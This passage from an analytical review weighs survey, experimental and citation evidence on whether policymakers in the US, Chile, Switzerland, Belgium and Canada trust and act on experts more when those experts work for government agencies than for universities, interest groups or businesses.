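The 2017 survey also found large differences between the parties. Universities were a source that 34 percent of Democrats would turn to, compared with 19 percent of Republicans. The gap was wider for advocacy organizations, which 65 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans chose. Republicans were more likely to choose industry, at 16 percent compared with 6 percent of Democrats. These differences remained when the researchers adjusted for legislators' gender and education.

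Republicans chose the state behavioral health agency more often than any other source. This is consistent with their party's general preference for less government spending, because they were choosing where to get information about services the agency oversees, not whether to give it more money. For a specialist who mainly wants Republican legislators to consult her, this is some evidence that a state agency is a better place to work than a university. The evidence covers only one policy area, and the researchers didn't adjust for which party held the governor's office. Republicans controlled more state governments than Democrats did in 2017, so many of these legislators were choosing an agency that answered to their own party.

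Party differences may partly reflect other attitudes. *Audience segmentation to disseminate behavioral health evidence to legislators* sorts legislators into three groups by their views, one of which it calls "budget-oriented skeptics with stigma". Only 18.3 percent of this group named universities as a primary source of behavioral health research, a significantly smaller share than in either of the other two groups. Budget impact mattered a great deal to these legislators, so they may avoid universities because academic papers seldom include estimates of what a program would cost the state.

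### Congressional staff

In the US Congress, staffers do much of the judging of experts. Kirshenbaum (2024) interviewed 26 current and former senior staffers in 2022, 15 from Democratic offices and 11 from Republican ones, for *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making*. She asked where they would look for information on PFAS (a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals), genetically modified organisms and climate change, and their answers hardly differed by subject.

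Congressional staffers in both parties usually turned first to their party's leaders. They also gave priority to sources inside government, including committee staff and agencies. Next they often went to industry lobbyists, ahead of universities. Staffers valued lobbyists because some had worked on a subject for many years and remembered what Congress had already tried. They mostly thought of academic scientists when the university was in their member's state, and many found academics out of touch with how policymaking works.

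Experience seemed to change which sources staffers used. Those who had served less than three years were the most likely to use the Congressional Research Service, the GAO, government agencies and the internet. The longest-serving staffers relied more on colleagues, committee staff and industry lobbyists. Government experts might therefore matter most to staffers who haven't yet built a network, but there were too few interviews to be confident of this.

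Several staffers told Kirshenbaum that many Republican aides openly distrust academics. A Democrat put it most bluntly, saying that Republicans would automatically distrust anything from a university. People tend to exaggerate the other side's faults, so this is weaker evidence than a Republican's account of her own views. One Republican complained that researchers are obsessed with statistical models that predict little, but that is a criticism of a method and would apply equally to an agency that used it.

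Whether policymakers know an expert may matter as much as where the expert works. Staffers said they relied on people they knew, or on friends of friends. Kirshenbaum also describes an earlier study of congressional staff by Timothy Petty and colleagues, which found that trusted relationships were the most important influence on how staff received information. State legislators in the 2012 survey rated the importance of receiving research from someone they know or respect at about 4.1 out of 5 on average. An expert whom an aide has known for years probably keeps most of her credibility with that aide when she changes jobs.

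Kirshenbaum once worked in the Senate and found her interviewees through personal contacts and their recommendations. Many said they wouldn't have spoken to another researcher. Her contacts gave her access to people who rarely take part in studies, but the 26 staffers don't represent Congress as a whole, so the interviews are better evidence of the reasons staffers give than of how common each view is.

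### Officials and their colleagues

Officials who rate government sources are rating organizations like their own and sometimes people they work with, so their answers don't show how legislators would rate the same sources. In *Disseminating health research to public health policy-makers and practitioners*, 72 public health policymakers divided points among sources of evidence by how much each influenced decisions. They gave researchers an average of 22 points and government departments or agencies 14. Policymakers and practitioners together gave for-profit organizations and journalists only 2 points each.

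These officials didn't rank government first, but the categories overlap. The questionnaire described researchers as, for example, the people who did the research or people the respondent already had a professional relationship with. An epidemiologist at a health department could fit this description as well as a professor. The 8-point gap may therefore show only that officials would rather hear about a study from someone who worked on it than from a department.

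Officials seem to depend heavily on their colleagues. In *Evaluating and Using Observational Evidence*, a small survey of health policymakers, 92 percent of those who answered the question listed existing academic research among the sources they used most often, and the same share listed other staff in their organization. While 92 percent of respondents found internal staff easy to understand, 42 percent named researchers and academic research among the most difficult sources to understand. Only 28 people completed the whole survey, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

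In a much larger project, Hall and Jennings surveyed the heads of US state agencies about 19 sources of information. They asked how much each agency relied on each source and how much weight it gave to the information. The first survey, in 2008, covered 12 types of agency in all 50 states (*Assessing the use and weight of information and evidence*). Jennings and Hall (2013) repeated it with 14 types of agency and received 212 responses (*Changing Patterns of Evidence Use*).

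Between the 2008 and 2013 surveys, the average score for consulting internal staff rose by 3.0 points on a five-point scale. Comparable agencies in other states gained 2.0 points and formal research and evaluations gained 1.8, while think tanks lost 1.4 and the news media lost 1.9. Jennings and Hall suggest that the financial crisis made agencies search harder for ways to save money. That could explain a modest change, but a 3-point rise would mean that agency heads went from hardly consulting their own staff to consulting them constantly, which is difficult to believe. A reversed scale would produce a similar pattern. If 1 meant heavy use in 2008 and light use in 2013, the most popular sources would appear to have gained the most and the least popular to have lost. The figures would then be a rough ranking, with an agency's own staff at the top and think tanks near the bottom. This is speculation,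 but the reported increase is too large to accept without checking for an error of this kind.

The list of 19 sources also makes it hard to compare experts by employer. It has separate entries for federal agencies, other agencies in the same state and agencies in other states, but no entry for universities. Academic work presumably falls under "scientific studies" or "professional literature", along with studies by government scientists.

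Officials may care less about who employs an expert than about whether they can use the research. Jennings and Hall summarize a survey of Australian public servants by Brian Head and colleagues, in which 53 percent gave high priority to the scientific quality of research. Respondents thought it even more important that research was timely, unbiased and clearly presented, with brief summaries and direct implications for policy. Agency scientists may find it easier to be timely because they know when their department will decide, while professors may find it easier to be, or at least appear, unbiased.

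### Giving the respectable answer

A general weakness of trust ratings is that policymakers know how a responsible policymaker is supposed to answer. In the 2012 survey, state legislators said it was very important that research be unbiased, rating this 4.3 out of 5 on average. They gave only 3.4 to whether research supported their position and rated political feasibility lowest. Yet they reported using research to justify a decision slightly more often than they reported considering a relevant study when making one. The survey's anonymity should have encouraged honest answers, but legislators may still have given answers that helped them think well of themselves.

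The congressional staffers whom Kirshenbaum interviewed were more candid. A Democrat described looking for experts and science that would support the party's position. A Republican told her, "Politics drove decision making more than actual evidence." If legislators behave the same way, some of the high ratings for universities may reflect their reputation more than a willingness to listen to them.

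*Identifying public health policymakers' sources* reports on a survey in which UK health policymakers chose their sources of information from a list. They most often picked NICE (the national body that issues guidance on health and care), government websites, and Directors of Public Health, who lead public health work in local areas. The researchers also mapped who actually got information from whom. The main sources in this network were mid-level managers in the National Health Service with no direct expertise in public health, and academics and researchers didn't appear in the network.

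The policymakers named respected government experts but got most of their information from other public employees who weren't experts. People in government posts had influence in this network, apparently because they were close at hand rather than because policymakers rated their knowledge highly. Records of which sources officials cite offer another check on ratings.

### What respondents mean by "government"

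The 2012 survey asked legislators to rate a "government source" without specifying which one. One legislator might have thought of the legislature's research bureau, another of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and a third of an unresponsive state department. The average rating of 3.3 could mean that most legislators find government research middling, or that half were thinking of a technical agency they would rate 4.2 and half of a department they would rate 2.4. The technical agency would then rank above universities, and the department below advocacy groups.

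The meaning of "government" can also change over time. A Republican legislator may see a federal agency as neutral under one president and hostile under the next, even if its scientists and their methods stay the same. A survey from a single year can't separate the legislator's opinion of the agency from her opinion of the people running it.

The 2017 survey named the state behavioral health agency, and nearly half of the legislators chose it. *Disseminating health research to public health policy-makers and practitioners* gave the Department of Health as its example of a government source. Neither set of answers can be applied to a defense ministry or a tax office, so questions about specific agencies would help.

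An interviewee in *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* recalled a budget crisis in which the legislature cut its staff drastically and closed the Assembly Office of Research, which had served one of its two houses. The California Research Bureau was meant to make up for some of the loss, but the interviewee said that after the cuts, the subject matter experts were the lobbyists. Although the state's executive departments still employed many specialists, the interviewee evidently didn't see them as a replacement for the legislature's own.

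## Whether the same message persuades more from a government source

A legislator can trust an agency scientist and still reject her advice. Cruz measured both trust and persuasion in his survey of Chilean politicians. He preregistered his hypotheses, recording them before he collected the data so that he couldn't change them later to fit the results. He expected politicians to trust interest groups less than academics or government agencies, and to find them less persuasive.

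### Whom Chilean politicians trust

The survey ran from March to May 2022 and went to mayors, local and regional councilors, governors, members of Congress and members of the convention that was drafting a new constitution. Before they read about any policy, Cruz asked them to imagine a politician in a similar position who had to learn about several policies quickly, and to rate how much that politician would trust information from each of six sources, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a lot). He worried that if he asked about their own trust, they would feel obliged to sound suspicious of lobbyists. People often project their own views onto an imaginary colleague, although some respondents may have described what they think of their real colleagues instead.

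| Source | Type | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| University of Chile academics | University | 5.9 |
| Environmental Evaluation Service | Government agency | 5.2 |
| Association for Affordable Housing | Invented interest group | 5.0 |
| Union of Bank Workers | Trade union | 4.6 |
| Oceana | Environmental group | 4.4 |
| Association of Private Banks | Business association | 3.6 |

The four interest groups averaged 4.3, so the agency scored about 0.9 points higher than a typical group and 0.7 points lower than the academics. Cruz describes the agency as technical and at least partly free of political appointments. A ministry under a prominent politician might have scored lower.

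The housing association was fictional, yet politicians trusted it almost as much as the agency, and the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. They seem to have given an unfamiliar group the benefit of the doubt and reserved their distrust for groups they knew. An expert at an obscure nonprofit may therefore gain less credibility from taking a government post than an expert at a famous campaign group would.

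Politicians on the left and right disagreed about the banking organizations. The union got 4.9 from the left and 3.9 from the right, while the bank association got 3.45 from the left and 4.2 from the right. The academics and the agency together averaged about the same on both sides, at 5.5 and 5.4. At least in Chile, politicians of both camps accepted the academics and the agency as fairly neutral.

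### The same criticism from different critics

Each politician then read short descriptions of three fictional policies, which Cruz had adapted from real proposals. Each description listed some benefits and ended with a criticism. Cruz randomly attributed the criticism to one of two sources and kept the rest of the text the same. The politicians rated each policy's outcome from 1 (very bad) to 10 (very good).

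In the nuclear case, the politicians read that investment in nuclear energy had increased energy production, lowered prices and reduced dependence on coal. They also read that a study had found harm to plants and animals near the plant. About half were told that the study came from the Environmental Evaluation Service, and the other half that it came from Oceana.

In the housing case, limits on new construction had reduced crowding and pollution, but either the University of Chile or the invented housing association warned that the limits were affecting housing prices and making it hard for new buyers to find a home. In the banking case, longer opening hours had helped people who previously couldn't use banking services, but either the bank association or the union claimed the change was bad for banks and their employees.

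Because the source always criticizes the policy, a lower score means the source was more persuasive. If politicians give more weight to sources they trust, the policy should score lower when the more trusted source criticizes it.

| Policy | Score with the more trusted critic | Score with the less trusted critic | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 3.8 (government agency) | 4.3 (Oceana) | .1 |
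| Housing | 5.5 (academics) | 5.4 (invented group) | .9 |
| Banking | 5.8 (union) | 6.2 (bank association) | .2 |

Only the nuclear case includes a government source. Politicians in that case rated the policy half a point lower when the criticism came from the agency. The p-value means that if the source made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Researchers usually require a figure below one in twenty before they claim an effect, so Cruz could not distinguish the gap from zero.

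He concludes that politicians' skepticism about interest groups doesn't make the groups less persuasive. He notes that this agrees with recent studies of ordinary citizens, in which the content of a message often mattered more than its source. But finding no difference doesn't show that the two sources are equally persuasive.

### How large an effect could the study have missed?

Cruz's appendix makes it possible to work this out for the nuclear case. After adjusting for the politicians' experience, he estimated a gap of 0.52 points among 242 politicians, with a standard error of 0.30. The 95 percent confidence interval is therefore

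0.52 ± 1.96 × 0.30, or about −0.07 to 1.11.

The data are consistent with the agency having no advantage, but also with its criticism lowering the policy's score by one point more than Oceana's does. A one-point effect would be larger than the ideological difference on the nuclear policy, which right-wing politicians rated about 0.8 points higher than left-wing politicians did.

If the true gap were 0.5 points, a study with this standard error would have about a 38 percent chance of finding a statistically significant result. Raising that chance, called the study's power, to the conventional 80 percent would require about 680 politicians.

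If a positive number means the more trusted source was more persuasive, Cruz's estimates are 0.52 for nuclear energy, −0.06 for housing and 0.36 for banking. Their average is 0.27, with a standard error of about 0.17 if the three estimates are independent. This rough average slightly favors the trusted sources, but the true effect could still be zero.

Cruz combined the cases in a different way, by comparing each politician's trust in the critic with her score for the policy. This result leaned in the opposite direction, with scores very slightly higher when trust was higher (p = .3). However, he randomized the critics, not how much each politician trusted them. Some people rate almost everything highly, including sources and policies. This would raise the two ratings together and could hide any tendency to take trusted critics more seriously. The comparisons between randomly assigned critics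 don't have this problem.

### Weak labels and few replies

The source labels appeared only once in each description, and Cruz himself thought they might be too subtle. But the politicians had just rated the same organizations, which should have made them more alert to the names.

A bigger problem is that nobody read a version without the criticism, so the study can't show whether the criticism changed any opinions. If politicians ignored it no matter who made it, the scores would be the same for both critics, even if politicians care a great deal about sources in other situations.

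Cruz reports that his team contacted about 2,700 politicians and had a response rate of about 13 percent. Random assignment still makes the comparison between critics fair among respondents, but respondents may differ from the politicians who didn't answer. Women made up 44 percent of the sample and 32 percent of the whole population of politicians. About 93 percent of respondents held local office, so the results provide very little evidence about members of Congress, who may deal with agencies and lobbyists much more often.

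The working paper also contains some small inconsistencies. The 13 percent response rate matches a figure of 353 in the appendix, but a sample of 300 would make it 11 percent. Oceana's trust rating is 4.4 in one place and about 4.65 in another, and Cruz describes the policy ratings once as a seven-point scale and elsewhere as a ten-point scale. He makes a more important mistake about the banking case. He writes that the result is the opposite of what the trust ratings would suggest, but the policy scored lower when the more trusted union criticized it, as he had predicted. The difference was too small to be statistically clear, but his description makes the evidence against source effects look stronger than it is.

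### Specialists and everyone else

How much the source of a message matters may also depend on how much a policymaker knows about the subject. La Pira, in *Is it who says it, or what they say?*, argues that legislators who specialize in an area care more about whether an argument is valid, while non-specialists are more likely to use the interests of the group behind it as a shortcut. He designed an experiment with congressional staffers that varied both the source and the content of lobbyists' messages, to test how opinions of a group and opinions of its arguments affect each other.

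His theory concerns lobbying groups, but it could extend to agencies. A legislator who has worked on energy for ten years can judge an agency scientist's evidence for herself, while a new committee member may have to consider whether someone in the scientist's job is likely to be right. A government post would then help an expert most with the legislators who know least about the expert's subject, provided they see the government as neutral.

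Cruz found no systematic difference between politicians with less than four years in office and those with more. But this is a poor test of La Pira's idea, because a politician can spend twenty years on a city council without learning much about nuclear energy.

### A government expert in a Swiss newspaper

A larger experiment did include government experts, but it measured their credibility, not whether they changed politicians' minds. Hanimann (2024), in *Experts*, surveyed 1,191 members of Switzerland's cantonal (regional) parliaments (response rate 46 percent). Each member read a quotation, supposedly from a newspaper, in which an expert supported either flu vaccination or screening for colorectal cancer.

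Hanimann randomly varied whether the expert worked for a university, the public administration or a pharmaceutical company. She also varied whether the expert cited research or only gave an opinion, and whether the expert called for more spending on information campaigns. The members then rated the expert's credibility on a seven-point scale.

The expert's employer mattered more than the other two features. Members found experts from universities and from the administration about equally credible, and company experts less credible. Government experts did better here than in the ratings from Chile or the 2012 survey of American state legislators, where universities were clearly ahead. The method may explain part of the difference. Respondents who see a list of sources compare them with each other, so even a slight preference for professors will show up in the ratings, whereas members in Hanimann's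 study judged one expert on one subject. Public health authorities also regularly give advice on vaccination and screening, and members might have found an official less credible on a subject such as the design of a new reactor.

Even combined, the three features had a modest effect. On flu vaccination, an academic who cited research and didn't campaign for anything scored 5.26, while a company expert who gave an opinion and called for more spending scored 4.60. Whether members already agreed with the expert made nearly twice as much difference, at 1.2 points.

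Members who felt that voters were watching them closely rated company experts more than half a point below academics. The other members made no clear distinction between the two. In *Big voter is watching you*, a 2024 article about the experiment, Hanimann suggests that members who feel watched hesitate to endorse experts whom constituents distrust or who may give unreliable advice. A legislator might then prefer an agency scientist to a company researcher partly because she can defend this choice to voters, even if she thinks the two experts are equally competent.

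Hanimann ran the same experiment with 2,465 Swiss citizens, and this time she also asked whether they intended to get the flu shot or the screening test. The three features affected citizens' intentions even more than they affected the expert's credibility. The source did seem to influence what people planned to do, which is a reason not to generalize too quickly from Cruz's study. But a flu shot is a personal decision, and a legislator voting on a vaccination program also has to consider the budget and her party. Hanimann didn't ask the politicians what they would do.

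### University experts and American policymakers

Experts outside government can persuade policymakers. Lee (2021), in *Do Policymakers Listen To Experts?*, surveyed 690 local officials, state legislators and legislative staff in the United States about needle exchanges, genetically modified food and rent control. Everyone read a short description of each debate. About half, chosen at random, also read in one sentence that experts "from several universities" had concluded that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, that genetically modified food is safe to eat, and that rent control does not increase the overall supply of affordable housing.

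Lee converted support for each policy to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 was the position that best fitted the experts' conclusion. The extra sentence moved the average by 0.09 on rent control and 0.08 on genetically modified food, or about half a step on a seven-point scale. It moved the average on needle exchanges by only 0.04, which Lee couldn't distinguish from zero. These changes are small, but policymakers had read only one sentence about subjects most of them already knew something about.

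Some policymakers moved against their own party's usual position. Gaines, who summarized the study for the American Political Science Association, presents this as evidence that expert opinion can overcome partisan bias. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to favor rent control, and the sentence moved them 0.06 towards the economists' view, though that estimate alone was only weakly significant. It moved Republicans about 0.11. Democrats were also more inclined to support a ban on genetically modified food, and they moved 0.08 towards the scientists' view.

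Lee's appendix, which also counts how many people took the experts' side at all, suggests that party still mattered. On rent control, 13 percent of Democrats did so without the sentence and about 5 percentage points more did with it, compared with 49 percent of Republicans without it and about 21 points more with it. This difference between the parties was statistically significant, and Lee accepts that his results can't rule out partisan reasoning. Policymakers were willing to move towards unwelcome evidence, but at least on rent control they seem to have moved more readily towards evidence that suited them.

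Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's analysis with his data and code and reproduced it almost perfectly. This confirms his calculations but doesn't show that another group of policymakers would react the same way. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a more recent experiment with American local officials, which also found that strong evidence can shift their attitudes.

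Lee's experiment can't show whether a government label would have helped. The expert sentence always named universities, so he compared a message from university experts with no message:

Y(university experts, finding) − Y(no message).

An expert who is thinking of moving from a university to an agency would want to know

Y(agency experts, finding) − Y(university experts, finding).

The first difference could be large while the second is zero. The first difference could also be large because policymakers trust universities in particular, in which case the same sentence from an agency would persuade them less.

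### Briefings by a legislative staffer

In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) went beyond surveys by changing what legislators knew about real bills. He worked with a staffer of the Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs, in an American state he doesn't name. The staffer approached 76 legislators to explain bills on veterans' affairs. He briefed 74 of them individually in person and one by phone, and for the last he briefed the legislator's assistant instead. Zelizer randomly selected 4 of 16 bills for each legislator's briefing, so he could compare the same legislator's behavior on bills she had and hadn't been briefed on.

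The staffer explained the problem each bill addressed, what the bill would cost and how it would change the law. His handouts named each bill's sponsors, but he didn't discuss what other politicians or interest groups thought of it. He also told legislators that the caucus hadn't endorsed any of the bills. Zelizer found that legislators cosponsored 8.1 percent of the bills without a briefing and 13.5 percent of the bills with one, an increase of about two-thirds.

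The briefings had the largest effect on legislators who often cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills, and hardly any on those who rarely did. They therefore seem to have worked more by helping likely supporters decide than by changing opponents' minds.

Information could also reduce support. The original draft of one bill contained a serious error, and the staffer told legislators about the draft's flaws. The sponsor later corrected the error, and 93 percent of the legislators who hadn't heard about the bill from the staffer voted for it. Support was about 17 percentage points lower among those who had, perhaps because they remained suspicious of the bill even after the correction. Zelizer warns against reading too much into this result, because it comes from one bill that he chose after seeing what happened to it.

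The staffer worked inside the legislature, but he worked for a group of members, so he wasn't a government expert in the way that an agency scientist is, or even an analyst at a nonpartisan legislative support agency. He also drew on information from the bills' sponsors, the legislature's fiscal office, federal agencies and academics, so what legislators heard from him came from both government and outside experts. As in Lee's study, the comparison was between a message and no message, so a professor with the same one-page summary might have done just as well if the legislators had agreed to see her.

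Legislators in this state also had unusually few other sources on veterans' affairs. They served part-time with little staff support, and none of the 737 groups with registered lobbyists represented veterans. The legislature had abolished its joint committee on the subject some years earlier. The effect should be smaller when an expert briefs legislators on a subject that dozens of lobbyists already cover.

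Zelizer also found that the effects of briefings spread to other legislators. When a legislator passes on what she learned, her colleagues may judge it by what they think of her, without knowing which expert it came from. The expert's employer would then matter mainly to the legislator who was briefed.

### What a high rating buys

Survey experiments put the message in front of everyone who takes part. Outside a survey, a legislator has to decide whether to read a brief at all, and the name on it may affect this decision. Its average effect is

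P(the legislator reads it) × the change in her opinion if she does.

Suppose a brief changes its readers' opinions by 0.3 points no matter who wrote it. If 60 percent of legislators read it when it comes from an agency and 20 percent read it when it comes from an unknown nonprofit, its average effect among all legislators is 0.18 points in the first case and 0.06 in the second. The agency would have three times the influence, even though an experiment like Cruz's would correctly show that its name made no difference to readers.

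Credibility may matter more at this earlier stage. The Canadian policy analysts in Doberstein's experiments judged the same research very differently depending on whose name was on it, and analysts like them help decide what reaches ministers. All 76 legislators whom Zelizer's staffer approached agreed to a meeting. Fewer might have agreed to meet an unknown outside expert, but nobody tested this by making the same offer on behalf of one.

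An expert's high rating seems to matter much less once a policymaker has read the message. Policymakers don't always agree with experts they trust, and an expert with an obvious interest can still raise lasting doubts. In Chile, the agency's advantage over an environmental group could be anywhere from zero to about one point out of ten.

How much credibility an expert would gain by moving to a government agency also depends on the job she leaves. The Swiss results suggest that a company researcher would gain some, and the Chilean ratings suggest the same for someone at a well-known advocacy group. A professor would gain none in Switzerland and would lose some trust in Chile.

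## Which sources officials cite and use in decisions

Policymakers often rely on research from their own agencies. In 1973 and 1974, the psychologist Nathan Caplan and his colleagues at the University of Michigan interviewed 204 senior officials in the US executive branch about how they used social science. The officials described 575 uses, and much of the research came from their own agencies. Robert Rich and Cheol Oh later found that officials working on mental health policy also preferred internal sources. In *Rationality and Use of Information in Policy Decisions* (2000), Rich and Oh argue that an agency's interests and routines better explain which information its officials use than the textbook assumption that decision-makers look for the best information available.

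These findings depend on what officials remember. An official probably remembers a report her staff wrote last month better than an article that shaped her thinking ten years ago. Caplan's interviews took place long before search engines, when getting a university study took much more effort. The findings also don't show that legislators would rely on the same research.

### Trust, convenience and relevance

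Officials might use in-house research because they trust it more, because it is easier to get, or because it answers the question they have. The reason matters to experts outside government, who can make their work easier to find but would have to join the government to benefit from any extra trust officials place in their colleagues.

Trust doesn't seem to explain much, since policymakers usually rate universities above government agencies. An official might still trust her own staff more than government researchers in general, because she knows how they work and can ask them what they left out. She may also trust them to be loyal and not embarrass the agency, even if she believes a professor knows more.

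The evidence for convenience is better, since the health policymakers in two of the surveys described earlier relied heavily on people who were close at hand or easy to understand.

Relevance is harder to separate from convenience, because an agency chooses what its researchers study. If the environment agency has to decide whether small towns may use the cheap lead kit, its scientists will test that kit on water from small towns, while a professor may have published a better study of a different kit. Caplan explained the gap between research and policy partly in this way. In his "two communities" theory, researchers and policymakers live in separate worlds with different values and rewards, so researchers often produce work that policymakers have little use for.

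An experiment could help distinguish these explanations. If convenience were all that mattered, officials would use university research as much as their own agency's once they had a clear two-page summary of it. If relevance mattered too, the summary would have this effect only when it answered their question. If they trusted their own agency more, they would give more weight to a summary with the agency's name on it than to an identical one with a university's name. Doberstein's method of switching names could test the last possibility if one of the names were the agency's.

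Officials might also use mostly in-house research just because there is more of it. Similarly, government experts can fill most of the seats at a hearing even if each one is no more likely to be invited than an outside expert.

### What members of parliament use

Most legislators don't have an agency working for them, so they have to get information elsewhere. In *Mechanisms of political responsiveness*, Willems, Maes and Walgrave (2024) surveyed 345 national and regional politicians in Belgium and Canada in 2015. Each politician wrote down their most important action of the past six months, such as drafting a resolution or asking a question in parliament. They then chose the source that had given them the idea and the two sources that had helped them most in developing it.

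| Source | Gave them the idea (%) | Helped them develop it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Interest groups | 21 | 39 |
| Their own party | 12 | 35 |
| Scientists or other experts | 5 | 27 |
| Government, including ministers' offices | 10 | 23 |
| Mass media | 12 | 18 |
| Citizens | 13 | 16 |
| Civil servants | 2 | 13 |
| Their own ideas | 22 | 10 |

Politicians could name twice as many sources for the second question, so the columns aren't directly comparable. As a share of all the answers in each column, scientists rose from about 5 percent to 15 percent and civil servants from 2 percent to 7 percent, but "government" rose only from 10 percent to 13 percent.

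Expert sources as a whole did matter more at the second stage. Willems and colleagues count scientists, civil servants and government as expert sources, and their statistical model implies that about 17.5 percent of politicians got the idea from one of these. About 54 percent named at least one of them as a help in developing the action. If politicians had simply drawn two sources at random in the same proportions as before, the figure would have been about

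1 − (1 − 0.175)² = 0.32, or 32 percent.

The researchers' explanation is that politicians choose problems voters care about and then need to know which solutions would work. Experts may therefore find it harder to put a new problem on the agenda than to help with one politicians have already noticed.

It is less clear whether officials used government experts more than outside experts. Politicians named scientists about twice as often as they named civil servants when developing an action, but the option they chose was "a scientist or other expert", which could include a scientist at a public laboratory. The "government" category includes ministers' personal advisers, whose job is to give partisan advice. In Belgium these advisers prepare much of the policy, and members of parliament have little contact with career officials, so a technical expert in a Belgian ministry might reach fewer legislators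 than she expects.

Interest groups were the most common source for developing an action, although policymakers tend to rate them as less trustworthy than academics. Willems and colleagues suggest that groups are useful because they can tell a politician both what a policy would do and who would support it. Professors and career officials usually offer only information about what the policy would do.

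The main comparison between the two stages covers only about 280 of the politicians. It also leaves out advice that led to no action. For example, a member of parliament would have had no reason to mention an expert who persuaded them to drop a bill, even though that expert had a lot of influence.

### The science each party cites

Citations in official documents don't depend on anyone's memory. *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) linked documents from US congressional committees and ideological think tanks to the scientific papers they cited. Democrats cited science nearly twice as often as Republicans in committees and five times as often in think tanks, according to Ruiz-Branch's news report *Policy decisions affected by party affiliation, views about science*.

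The parties also tend to cite different papers. In a follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) examined committee reports, hearings and think tank publications, which contained roughly 425,000 citations to nearly 200,000 papers. Both parties cited 6.7 percent of the papers, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science*.

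The share of papers cited by both parties, 6.7 percent, is low partly because the average paper had only about two citations. Many must have had just one, and a paper with one citation can't have been cited by both parties. The share would be fairly low even if the people who wrote these documents ignored party when choosing what to cite. To measure the effect of party, we would have to compare 6.7 percent with the share we would expect if party played no role in those choices.

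The gap in how often the parties cite science has other possible causes. Democratic and Republican chairs choose different subjects, and a committee writing about climate change will have more papers to cite than one writing about the structure of an agency. Hearing records also include material from witnesses, so some citations may reflect whom the committee invited.

These comparisons are between parties, so they don't show whether committees prefer papers by government scientists to papers by professors. They suggest that whether Congress uses an expert's published work could depend a good deal on which party controls the committee, even if she works for the government.

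### Who supplies evidence to regulators

US federal agencies normally have to publish a draft of a new regulation, invite written comments from anyone, and consider them before issuing the final version. Public bodies, companies, universities and nonprofits can therefore all advise the same officials on the same draft. Agencies also ask for comments when they are only gathering information.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied citations in comments on AI policy. They started with 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets, the public files that agencies open for a proposal or a request for information. They removed comments shorter than two pages, near-duplicates from mass campaigns and files without readable text, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against about 100 comments they had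 annotated by hand.

Long comments contain more citations, so the researchers adjusted for length. Their model is approximately

expected citations = exp(1.389 + t + 1.261 × L),

where t depends on the type of commenter and L is the logarithm of the comment's word count minus its average. For a comment of typical length, L is 0. A business has t = 0, so its expected number of citations is exp(1.389), or about 4.0. A public body has t = 0.767, which gives exp(2.156), or about 8.6. The ratio between the two is 2.15.

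| Commenter | Citations relative to a business at equal length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 1.74–3.32 |
| Civil society organization | 2.32 | 1.83–2.95 |
| Government | 2.15 | 1.29–3.59 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33–2.08 |
| Business | 1.00 | – |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48–0.79 |

The first four types didn't differ reliably, so this is no evidence that government experts supply more sources than university or nonprofit experts. The difference from businesses is clear, but it is about as large as the difference between one comment and another twice as long.

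In comments of equal length, public bodies cited research articles about 5.6 times as often as businesses did, and universities cited them about 8 times as often. Public bodies also cited government documents about 3.4 times as often as businesses did. Businesses cited websites far more often than research.

All of these data measure what commenters cited, and Tran and colleagues say they don't know how the citations affected regulators. Many of the dockets haven't led to a regulation. Officials may also have left a comment with many citations unread and changed a draft because of a phone call from a company. (The paper is inconsistent about how many dockets it covers, since one of its statistical tables lists 26 instead of 40.)

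Counting citations is also an imperfect way to measure evidence. A comment that links to three news articles would score higher than one in which a company describes the results of its own safety tests without citing any sources, even though regulators may not be able to get those results anywhere else.

Tran and colleagues describe civil society organizations as "honest brokers", a term from the political scientist Roger Pielke for experts who widen the range of options that policymakers consider. They describe businesses, by contrast, as "issue advocates", who promote a particular option. But their data don't record which policies a comment supported, so an advocacy group could cite court cases, government reports and scientific papers that all favor its side and still look like an honest broker on this measure.

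The comparison also leaves out specialists at the agency writing the rule, the government experts with the most direct role in it. They don't need to submit comments because they can draft the text or advise the people who do. The public bodies in the data commented from outside that agency. Working for the agency writing a rule, rather than another part of government, could easily make more difference to an expert's influence on it than working for government rather than a university.

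### Citing a comment and acting on it

Rachel Topazian and colleagues (2024) surveyed 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to Tran and colleagues' summary, the respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. This is plausible, since an agency that has already decided to regulate a chemical needs to know what the limit should be, but it is also what one would expect responsible regulators to say.

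If this is right, working for the government wouldn't give a commenter much of an advantage. Commenters would do well if they had good data, as some government experts do because they run monitoring programs. A company with measurements from its own factories might do just as well, even if regulators doubted its motives.

Alexander Love (2026) analyzed 854 final federal rules from 2017 to 2023 in *Hearing, Not Heeding*. Tran and colleagues report that roughly two-thirds of the citations to public comments in these rules came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to protect their rules in court while keeping control over the content.

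The law gives agencies good reason to respond to comments on their proposed rules. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, explains that courts long considered an agency's responses to comments when deciding whether its rule was arbitrary. About a decade ago the Supreme Court also described considering and responding to comments as a procedural duty. An agency therefore has to take particular care with a comment from a trade association that might sue, even if the agency's own scientists think it is nonsense. In such a case, counting citations would overstate how much weight the agency gave the association.

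However, a comment can influence an agency that cites it without changing the draft rule. Suppose the draft rule on lead kits requires a second test, the manufacturers object, and a professor's comment persuades the agency to keep the requirement. It can also be wrong to credit a commenter with a change she asked for, because the agency may have already decided on it for other reasons.

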